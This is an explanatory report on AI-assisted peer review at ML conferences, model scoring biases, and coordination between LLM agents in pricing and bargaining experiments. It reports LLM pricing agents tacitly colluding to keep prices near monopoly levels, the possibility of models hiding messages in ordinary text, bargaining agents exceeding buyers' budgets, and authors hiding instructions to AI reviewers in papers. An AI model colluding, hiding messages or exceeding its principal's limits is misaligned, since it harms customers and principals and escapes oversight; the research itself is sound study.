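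### What this means for applicants

Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their experiment can't show whether today's evaluators put people who write their own letters at a disadvantage. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between human-written and machine-written applications with models from 2026. In the Dutch experiment, both ChatGPT and the recruiters gave higher grades to the letters ChatGPT had helped to write.

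A preference for machine text over human text nevertheless seems more likely to matter in hiring than self-preference. Models showed this preference when choosing between products and between résumé summaries, and in both cases people who read the same texts disagreed with them. The critics' corrections don't remove it, because those corrections compare models with one another. Its size in current models is unknown, and Pagan and colleagues' results suggest it would be smaller when the evaluator also has the CV. Labels probably matter least, since cover letters are rarely labelled with the model that wrote them.

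Unlike an exam question, a cover letter has no right answer, so researchers have to choose another standard for judging its quality. A panel of models would share the preference that researchers are testing for. Recruiters are better judges, but they may respond to the same polish. Job performance would be the best standard, but employers know this only for the people they hire.

Whether a model appears biased can depend on what its judgements are compared with. On Freelancer.com, employers still favoured tailored proposals in 2024, when tailoring no longer predicted good work. A model that scored such proposals higher would have appeared unbiased when compared with those employers, but a comparison with job performance would have shown that the model and the employers were making the same mistake.

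## Peer review: what happens when papers and reviews are both AI-assisted

Outsiders rarely see how an employer's model evaluated a letter, but machine-learning conferences publish much more about their reviews. Each paper usually goes to three or four reviewers, who write comments and score it without knowing the authors' names. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and can change their scores, and a senior researcher called an area chair writes a "metareview" recommending acceptance or rejection. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) puts all of this on a public website, OpenReview, even for papers it rejects.

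Because reviewers also write a text, researchers can look for signs of AI in both the paper and the review, and fill in all four cells of the table in the first section. They can also compare an AI-assisted review with a human review of the same paper. As in other settings, they can't detect when a reviewer uses a model only to read the paper.

### How much of it is written with AI

The best-known count comes from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detectors. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that more than half involved some AI. In 9% of the papers, more than half the text was AI-generated. When Pangram ran the same detector on reviews from 2022, it labeled no human review as fully AI-generated. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but Pangram was testing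 its own product, and the test doesn't measure how many generated reviews the detector misses.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) instead used Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the method attributed more than 15% of it to a model. By this measure, 3.3% of papers but 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

Peer review data also include a count of two-sided exchanges, which is missing for email and hiring. At ICLR 2024, both the paper and the review were AI-assisted in 168 of 27,859 paper-review pairs (0.6%). AI-assisted papers got AI-assisted reviews more often than other papers did (23% against 15%). One possible reason is that some research areas use more AI on both sides.

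A typical human review has only about 450 words, which is very little for the word-frequency method, so Sharma and colleagues must have misclassified some texts. Such errors usually shrink the measured differences between categories and would make a real interaction effect look smaller.

### An apparent kindness to AI-assisted papers

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two other large conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their main results come from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because the other two publish few rejected papers. These are the average scores there, on a scale from 1 to 10:

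| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human paper** | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| **AI-assisted paper** | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but especially to AI-assisted ones:

(4.78 − 4.15) − (5.37 − 5.12) = 0.38

Research areas differ in how much AI people use and in how generously they score, so the researchers fitted a regression that adjusts for area:

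score = a + b₁ × (AI paper) + b₂ × (AI review) + b₃ × (both) + area

The coefficient b₃ measures the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers. Its estimated value was 0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53), almost the same as the raw figure.

The regression still compares scores for different papers, so it does not establish that models favour models, as they did in several laboratory tests. If the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews happened to be better than those that got human reviews, their scores would be higher without any favouritism.

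### Two reviews of the same paper

To rule this out, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind and subtracted each paper's average human score from its average AI-assisted score. The difference was 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for human papers. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers was therefore only 0.096 points (p = 0.058), about a quarter of the apparent effect.

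To control for quality, they then set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its score as a measure of the paper's quality, and compared the remaining reviews. AI-assisted reviewers gave weak papers, those with a set-aside score of 3 or below, about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviewers did. The gap almost disappeared for better papers. The table shows how much extra leniency AI-assisted papers received at each quality level.

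| Set-aside score | AI-assisted papers | Human papers | Extra kindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or below | 173 | 2,595 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.09 |
| 8 or above | 29 | 1,287 | +0.37 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, they average about 0.05 points.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient to weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers benefit more because more of them are weak. In the table, 52% of AI-assisted papers are in the weakest group, compared with 28% of human papers. If AI-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every weak paper and nothing to the rest, AI-assisted papers gain an average of 0.11 points more than human papers. This is close to the observed gap of 0.096 and requires no favouritism toward AI-assisted papers. The same leniency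 could not explain the gap of 0.38, most of which came from comparing different papers.

The conclusion is still slightly stronger than the data support. There are few AI-assisted papers outside the weakest group, and one reviewer's score is a noisy measure of quality. When the researchers ran the regression separately at each quality level, it still showed extra leniency of about half a point for papers of middling quality. They discount this result because it again compares different papers, which seems right. A real preference of about a tenth of a point would be hard to detect with this data, but a preference of 0.38 points is unlikely.

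Among accepted papers alone, the regression found no significant extra leniency at any of the three conferences. This result is of limited value because papers are accepted largely for their high scores, and the leniency was towards weak papers.

### When a model chooses the score

A person submitted the score in all of these reviews, whatever the model had contributed. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences to see how a model would score them alone. GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whether human reviewers had thought it good or bad. This bunching of scores, called rating compression, makes good and bad papers hard to tell apart.

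When a model's review scores fall within a narrow range, it can easily appear to favour AI-assisted papers. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5 without looking at it. Human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers 4.15 on average and human papers 5.12, so the model's scores would be 2.35 points higher than theirs for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 points higher for human papers. The model would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points, even though it can't tell the two kinds apart.

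GPT-4o scored AI-assisted ICLR papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and human-written papers 1.62 points higher, a difference of 0.625. Among accepted papers, which human reviewers had all scored fairly high, the difference was −0.04.

The 0.625 is an interaction effect by the arithmetic of the first section, because AI-assisted papers gain more from an AI reviewer than human papers do. But they gain more because they are weaker on average, and an equally weak paper written without AI would gain about as much.

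The leniency of real AI-assisted reviews was much smaller, about a quarter to a third of a point. Emi argues that higher scores in AI reviews show that reviewers are outsourcing their judgement, but if they were simply copying the model's score, the scores should have been much higher. Reviewers may lower the score a model suggests, ask it to be more critical, or use it only to write up an opinion they already have. Lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI.

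Even this milder leniency makes reviews less useful. Human reviewers' scores matched the final decision (above 5 for accepted papers) 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for AI-assisted reviewers. Among papers with a set-aside score of 5, when AI-assisted reviewers didn't match the decision, they had nearly always recommended accepting a paper that the conference rejected.

### The area chair's model

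Area chairs can also use AI to write metareviews, which summarise the reviews. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews were AI-assisted. After controlling for average score, research area and disagreement between reviewers, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher for papers with AI-assisted metareviews. This is equivalent to a 55% chance of acceptance rather than 50%. The published confidence interval is implausibly narrow for a sample of about 19,000 papers, but an interval several times as wide would still exclude zero difference.

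GPT-4o was too strict as an area chair. Given the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Yet the same model was too generous as a reviewer. Both errors may have arisen because it applied the labels on the scoring scale literally, without accounting for how high an 8 is in practice.

Area chairs evidently weren't just copying such recommendations. They may prefer to use AI for acceptances, which need little more than a summary, and write rejections themselves because those need a careful argument. In that case the decision would influence whether they use AI, and the 24% would not be evidence of how AI affects decisions.

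### Generated papers and generated reviews

The ICLR data mostly concern people who used AI for part of a paper or review. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated the extreme case in *LLM-REVal*, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write a complete paper from each paper's keywords. Three other models then reviewed both the human and the AI papers.

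| Reviewing model | Human papers | Generated papers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 |

These differences are small, but they changed many decisions because the scores were so close together. With an acceptance threshold of 6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have accepted 49% of the human papers and 71% of the generated ones. GPT-5.5 showed the largest preference for generated papers, although another company's models had written them, so this doesn't look like self-preference.

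Li and colleagues also had thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science compare pairs of papers without knowing who had written them. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the generated one in 33.3%, and judged the rest ties.

The percentages make that result look stronger than it is. Annotators made two judgements on each of 15 pairs, and these split 17 to 10 with three ties. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers had also picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the generated paper most, where those reviewers were most likely to be wrong. The check shows that people didn't share the models' strongest preferences, but it doesn't show which papers people would prefer across all 100 pairs.

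The generated papers also contained no real experiments. Running them would have been too expensive, so the agent predicted its results instead, and the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. The cap kept the generated papers from winning by claiming larger improvements. Even so, their evidence was invented, so none of them deserved acceptance as science. The reviewers had no way of checking that evidence and were judging ideas and presentation.

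### Why one study found favouritism and the other did not

*LLM-REVal* does not have human scores for all the generated papers, so it can compare only the scores given by model reviewers. Its difference of 0.14 to 0.33 points is therefore not an interaction effect between author type and reviewer type, and part of it could reflect paper quality. Sharma and colleagues had both model and human reviews of the same papers to compare.

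Rating compression can't fully explain the results in *LLM-REVal*, however. It can shrink the gap between good and bad papers, but it can't make the worse ones score higher. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviewers still scored AI-assisted papers below human ones (4.78 against 5.37), but in *LLM-REVal* the order was reversed. If the human papers really were better, the models must have been responding to something other than quality.

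Style is the most likely explanation. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text in human papers without changing the results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Clearer writing might deserve a higher score, and no human reviewers judged the polished versions, so the result isn't conclusive. But it is consistent with the tests in the previous section, in which models preferred machine-written product descriptions and people did not.

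The two studies can therefore both be right. A model that scores a wholly generated paper may favour its style. Little of this preference seems to remain when people write papers with some help from AI and reviewers use AI but choose the scores themselves.

Li and colleagues also found a bias against papers about the failures and risks of AI, regardless of who wrote them. They paired these papers with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. All three models scored the papers about failures and risks lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. An author can't easily avoid this by rewriting, because the bias is against the paper's subject. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low at the end of the simulation were about failures or risks. After five revisions, such papers averaged between 4.75 and 5.75, depending on the model.

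### Do newer models score better?

GPT-4o is an old model, and its compression isn't typical of the best newer ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' review scores for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with those of human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted minus rejected papers | Correlation with human scores |
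| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

All three models gave scores that were too high. For GPT-5 this was largely a shift, in the sense used earlier for polished emails, so its scores would still be useful if a constant were subtracted. The scores from Llama and Qwen had collapsed, meaning that accepted and rejected papers got nearly the same marks.

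In a larger comparison, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared reviews by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with human reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks, which are much rarer. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected ones a median of 4, as the human reviewers did. Gemini scored both groups two points higher.

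None of the models distinguished talks from posters, whereas the median human score was 6.5 for talks and 5.3 for posters. The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference used their scores to make these decisions. The comparison also used the average score of several people but only a single review by each model. Still, the models didn't use the ends of the scale, which matters most when distinguishing very good papers from merely good ones.

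### Four reviews that are worth less than four

Conferences ask for several reviews so that one reviewer can notice what another missed. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that AI reviewers agree too much for this to work. They had models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and used embeddings to measure how similar the reviews were. Pairs of human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for pairs of AI reviews.

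AI reviewers also repeated themselves from one paper to the next. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470 when people wrote them, 0.553 when Claude did, and 0.646 when GPT-5.1 did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of more than 1% of them. The effect was much smaller in the reviews ICLR received, where average similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

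The AI reviewers' scores also agreed more with one another than with the human scores, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.15. Some of the agreement among AI reviewers may reflect real merits that human reviewers overlooked. But if half of the variation in reviewers' errors is shared, averaging four reviews is only as accurate as averaging 1.6 independent ones.

This loss occurs even when only the reviewers use AI. When a model also rewrote the papers, the similarity between AI reviews of the same paper rose only from 0.882 to 0.891. Rewriting had a larger effect on scores. Baumann and colleagues found that automated rewriting, with no new experiments, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. They see this as evidence that authors can game AI reviewers, and their examples include added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. No human reviewers scored the rewritten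 papers, so it is unclear how much of the gain was deserved.

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predicted the final decision for 8,015 real papers that had both human and AI reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Part of this gap is expected because there were more human reviews, and an average of more scores is more reliable. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated, which would make those reviews worse predictors even if they were right.

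Abdulhai and colleagues compared the content of human and AI-generated reviews for about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper had one review that Pangram classified as fully human and one that it classified as fully generated. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses listed in the reviews into categories. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. Generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

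A mix of human and AI-generated reviews might cover more than either kind alone. But if generated reviews replaced human ones, authors would have reason to spend less effort on being clear and more on whatever gets good reviews from the models. Clarity for human readers might then go unrewarded just when generated text makes papers harder to tell apart.

The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human reviews of the same papers. Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference for earlier years using another detector. Models give much higher scores without human involvement, and GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 in Baumann and colleagues' simulation. The score is a separate box on the review form, so many people who paste in generated text apparently still choose the score themselves.

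### What conferences allow, and what they catch

Grant funders mostly forbid reviewers to judge proposals with AI, but conferences have no common rule. Fichtl and colleagues surveyed 63 AI conferences in May 2026. About half allowed reviewers to use AI for some purposes, usually help with language, while 21% banned it and 27% had no policy. Of 48 leading medical journals, 58% banned reviewers from using AI.

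ICLR lets authors and reviewers use LLMs if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. According to Emi's summary of the rules, having a model write an entire review may breach the conference's code of ethics. For 2026, ICLR said it would reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. It also rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references (citations of works that don't exist).

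In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes the two policies ICML introduced for 2026 after surveying reviewers. Under Policy A, reviewers may not use LLMs. Under Policy B, they may use one to understand a paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but they may not ask it for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors. Authors can insist on Policy A or allow Policy B.

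Sharma and colleagues worry that matching authors and reviewers by policy will send weak AI-assisted papers to lenient reviewers, so more of them will be accepted. The design limits this risk by also assigning some Policy A reviewers to papers that allow Policy B, and ICML planned to compare scores under the two policies and adjust for systematic differences. An author's choice of policy is also a poor guide to whether the paper was written with AI, since ICML lets all authors use AI for writing.

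Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who organised ICML, report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A used LLMs in 795 reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the people reviewing on those papers' behalf had broken the policy. None of these reviewers had been assigned to Policy A despite strongly preferring Policy B.

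The organisers had put invisible marks in the PDFs that could reveal when someone had copied a review straight from a model, and a person checked every case. They put the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000, but they say the method may catch only the most careless users. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI was higher. The ICML figure can't be compared directly with Pangram's 21% for ICLR, because the rules and detection methods were different. Some authors have also broken rules by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences punish with rejection.

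Other conferences are trying AI reviewing openly. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every paper in its 2026 main track a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves. In its *ai reviewing experiment*, NeurIPS is testing two kinds of LLM help on volunteers in its main track. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which kind of help each volunteer had. NeurIPS still bans reviewers from using LLMs in its track for evaluations and datasets.

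Authors also get official help. Before the 2026 deadline, ICML offered them feedback from a Google tool, which covered about 4,500 papers and usually took half an hour. This feedback could improve papers but make AI reviews less useful. As Emi points out, many authors have already seen the obvious criticisms a model would make. If they fix those problems before submitting, a reviewer who asks a similar model will learn less than one who reads the paper. This interaction effect wouldn't require any favouritism, but nobody seems to have measured it.

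## Coordination between model instances without an agreement

An author's model and a reviewer's model that agree about papers can look as if they were working together. So can an applicant's model and the employer's model that scores her letter, or two agents that haggle over a price. (An agent is a model that takes actions for someone, such as making offers.) At least three different things could be going on:

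- **Explicit collusion:** the parties communicate and agree on what to do. Two sellers' agents might message each other and fix a price, and models could in principle hide such messages in ordinary-looking text.
- **Tacit coordination:** the parties act as if they had an agreement, without communicating one. Two petrol stations may both keep prices high because each expects the other to match any cut.
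- **Shared bias:** each party does what it would have done anyway. If two models both answer "blue" when someone asks for a colour, they have the same habit, but neither is responding to the other.

To coordinate without an agreement, each party needs some way to predict what the other will do. Two people who want to meet in Paris but can't call each other may both go to the Eiffel Tower because it stands out. Economists call such an option a focal point. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes another way to coordinate, in which each agent knows that the other reasons exactly as it does. Copies of one model are the obvious candidates.

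### Replacing one of the models

A practical way to test whether an outcome depends on both sides having the same model is to replace the model on one side with a different one of equal quality and see whether the outcome changes.

Models of exactly equal quality are hard to find, but trying all four pairings gets round this. Suppose that models A and B each bargain as buyer and as seller, and that these are the average prices (the numbers are invented):

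| | A buys | B buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A sells** | $100 | $106 |
| **B sells** | $94 | $100 |

If A is selling and B replaces A as the buyer, the price rises by $6. That might suggest that the two copies of A had been going easy on the buyer. But A is simply the better negotiator in both roles, and comparing all four pairings shows this:

effect of sharing a model = average of same-model pairs − average of mixed pairs = $100 − $100 = 0

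The test can't distinguish tacit coordination from shared bias, because a new model might remove either. An unchanged outcome also doesn't rule out coordination, because two different models can coordinate too. To distinguish coordination from bias, researchers have to change what the parties gain by acting alike and see whether their behaviour changes.

### The argument for concern

The worry about senders' and receivers' models rests on four premises:

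1. Both sides often run copies or close relatives of one model.
2. Such models share standards and habits.
3. Together they reach outcomes that neither principal (the person or organisation each model acts for) would choose.
4. Neither principal notices.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how often both sides use the same model. If three companies supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of the models on each side, and people chose independently, both sides would use models from the same company in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of exchanges. They would use the same model less often, since each company sells several. The premise is plausible, but the other three matter more, because models from different companies also have much in common.

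### How alike are copies?

The best evidence on shared habits comes from a simple game. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name 12 things, including a city, a colour and a number. Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to match a partner they couldn't communicate with, and the rest had to give a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

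| | Any answer will do | Partners should match | Partners should differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The first column measures shared bias, since nobody had a reason to match. Replacing a copy with a different model lowers agreement from 58% to 36%, still well above the human figure.

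The change from the first column to the second measures tacit coordination. When any number would do, the models picked 1 in only 5.8% of cases, but when they had to match a partner they picked it in 78.8%, so they weren't just repeating a habit. But the instruction to match raised agreement by similar amounts for all three groups: 14 points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. The copies' advantage is that they start out so alike. This left them less room to improve, but nothing here suggests that they have a special talent for coordinating.

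That advantage becomes a handicap when partners need to give different answers. Copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, although they could easily list many valid ones. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, and describe both failures to coordinate and unwanted coordination, such as collusion, as dangers.

Copies might also treat one another differently if they knew they were interacting with copies. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) called the possible consequences "mirror risks". So far the effects look small or inconsistent. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 points in tasks where partners had to match and fell by 2 points in tasks where they had to differ.

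*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions in five or six of nine combinations of prompts, but not always in the same direction. When told this, most models contributed less if their instructions favoured the group and more if their instructions were selfish, a pattern that loyalty to copies wouldn't produce.

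### Rival sellers

Tacit coordination between models is easiest to see in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the rival was also a machine.

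The researchers ran this experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both led to prices above the competitive level, where neither firm could gain by changing its own price for a single round. The instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices than those that mentioned how lower prices usually sell more, and they brought profits close to monopoly levels. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

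The agents responded to each other's prices, so a shared preference for high prices wouldn't fully explain why prices stayed high. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to lower its own for several rounds. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, that agent then set higher prices. The agents' expectations about their rival therefore seem to have kept prices up.

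Does this depend on both firms having the same model? Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one thing at a time, using small open-weight models:

| Pair of agents | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical agents | 22% |
| One agent replaced by a smaller model from the same series | 21% |
| One agent told to care only about immediate profit | 10% |
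| One agent unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One agent replaced by a simpler program that learns by trial and error | 2–8% |

Coordination weakened when the programs differed in goals, information or type, but using a smaller model from the same family hardly affected it. This experiment did not include models from competing companies.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared markets that used a single model with markets that mixed models, using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. Four firms competed for 200 rounds in each run, with 20 runs for each of 11 combinations of models. Lee scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopoly would earn. The single-model markets averaged 0.40, and the six two-model markets averaged 0.36. Only the market with one model from each company was clearly less collusive, at 0.02.

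Scores varied widely between models. Claude-only markets scored 0.79 and DeepSeek-only markets 0.24. GPT-only markets scored −0.15 because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude were the most collusive, at 0.92. The results for particular pairs are uncertain because each had only 20 runs, but collusion seems to have depended more on which models were in a market than on whether they were the same. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

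Pricing provides real-world evidence of an interaction effect, though not from language models. Assad and colleagues, whose work Lee summarises, studied German petrol stations that competed with one local rival. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

These results make tacit coordination credible, but they don't support the premise that it produces outcomes neither principal would choose. The principals here are the firms, which earn more at their customers' expense. In a test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that telling the agents to avoid collusion moved prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. A firm that profits from the high prices has little reason to add that instruction.

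### What competition law covers

Lee notes that competition law generally treats coordination as illegal only if there is an agreement. Firms that charge the same high price without an agreement have usually not broken the law, even if their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. This leaves a gap in the law when software coordinates without anyone intending it to.

The gap has limits. A law firm quoted by Fish and colleagues warns companies against adopting a pricing tool on the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. Such an understanding could itself be evidence of an agreement. Regulators can also target the exchange of data, as the US Justice Department did in its case against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the department, said in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

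Most exchanges between senders and receivers fall outside these rules because the two sides, such as an applicant and an employer, don't compete. A buyer and a seller are supposed to agree on a price. The rules seem more relevant to two employers whose models converge on the same low wage offer.

### Buyers and sellers

In bargaining, every dollar the buyer overpays goes to the seller, so no price can be bad for both. Both principals lose only if a worthwhile deal fails, takes too long or includes the wrong terms. A quick agreement on a middle price may still look suspicious, as though the agents put reaching a deal ahead of their principals' interests.

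Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an example from December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without consulting them during the negotiations. One agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike and another offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators also reliably settled near the middle of the range that both sides could accept, so a middle price isn't evidence that two agents share a model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that models accept most offers, which suggests they are easily satisfied.

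A bigger concern for principals is which two offers the price falls between. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much weight the agents' instructions gave to price. If the bike's seller had opened at $95 and the buyer had still offered $55, splitting the difference would have given $75, and the buyer would have paid $10 more because the seller opened higher, whichever models were involved.

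Existing experiments provide more evidence about unequal models than about shared ones. *Project Deal* ran four versions of its market in parallel, two with only Claude Opus 4.5 and two in which some people got the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63, compared with $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku. Some of that gap probably comes from different items changing hands. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The experiment didn't test replacing one side's model with a different model of equal quality, and all the models came from one company.

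Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points. Some agents also failed their principals in ways that can occur even when the other agent isn't a copy of the same model. Buyers' agents sometimes exceeded their budgets, and sellers' agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale price. Buyers' agents with generous budgets also settled too easily, although their instructions were to pay as little as possible.

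One finding does suggest that sharing a model has an effect. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models generally reached a deal more often with opponents from their own series than with others, though GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Related models could understand each other better, or they could give in to each other more easily, and the deal rate alone can't show which. Imas and colleagues, in a bargaining study also cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found no evidence that AI-mediated negotiations are more alike than human ones.

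The premise that principals don't notice has better support. In *Project Deal*, people rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 was balanced, and gave deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Asking the model may not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

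### Application letters and papers

If a résumé gets a high score from a model made by the same company as the model that wrote it, screening the résumé with another company's model would test whether self-preference raised the score. Pagan and colleagues' experiment with cover letters suggests that switching models would change the score little on average, because self-preference was small once the evaluators were also given the CV.

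Any remaining advantage probably comes from shared bias. The writing model usually has no information about which model will screen the résumé, so it can't adapt to that screener. If researchers gave it that information and its résumés then scored higher with that screener alone, the writer would be adapting to the screener. The adaptation would still be one-sided unless the screener also adapted to the writer.

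An author's model and a reviewer's model may agree on what a good paper is even when they come from different companies. In *LLM-REVal*, replacing the DeepSeek reviewer with GPT-5.5 strengthened the apparent favouritism towards papers written by DeepSeek. If this is a bias, many models share it, and banning author and reviewer models from the same company wouldn't remove it.

In both cases, the premise that *neither* principal would choose the outcome is too strict. Applicants and authors are happy with undeserved high scores, which harm the employer in the first case and the conference and its readers in the second. The argument for concern is more convincing if it requires only that somebody who relied on an independent judgement didn't get one.

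The clearest case of an outcome that neither principal would choose involves two receivers. Ballestero and colleagues calculate what happens when two employers hire from the same pool of candidates, half of whom are highly productive. Each employer's agent can examine either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents examine different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both examine the same ones, they make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69%. Both employers would therefore prefer their agents to choose differently, but copies did worst at this task in the naming game. The result is a calculation rather than an observation, but the problem can arise without collusion, and neither firm could detect it from its own records.

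### The case for models that understand each other

Agents that deal easily with each other could save their principals a lot of trouble. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for an ideal negotiator, but extra rounds matter much less when no person has to sit through them. In *Project Deal*, 46% of the participants who answered said they would pay for such an agent.

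A shared model may also be fairer than two models of unequal strength. A Haiku user who faces an Opus user loses a few dollars on an average deal and doesn't notice, and giving both users Opus would remove that disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues use two equally strong agents as their baseline for a fair negotiation.

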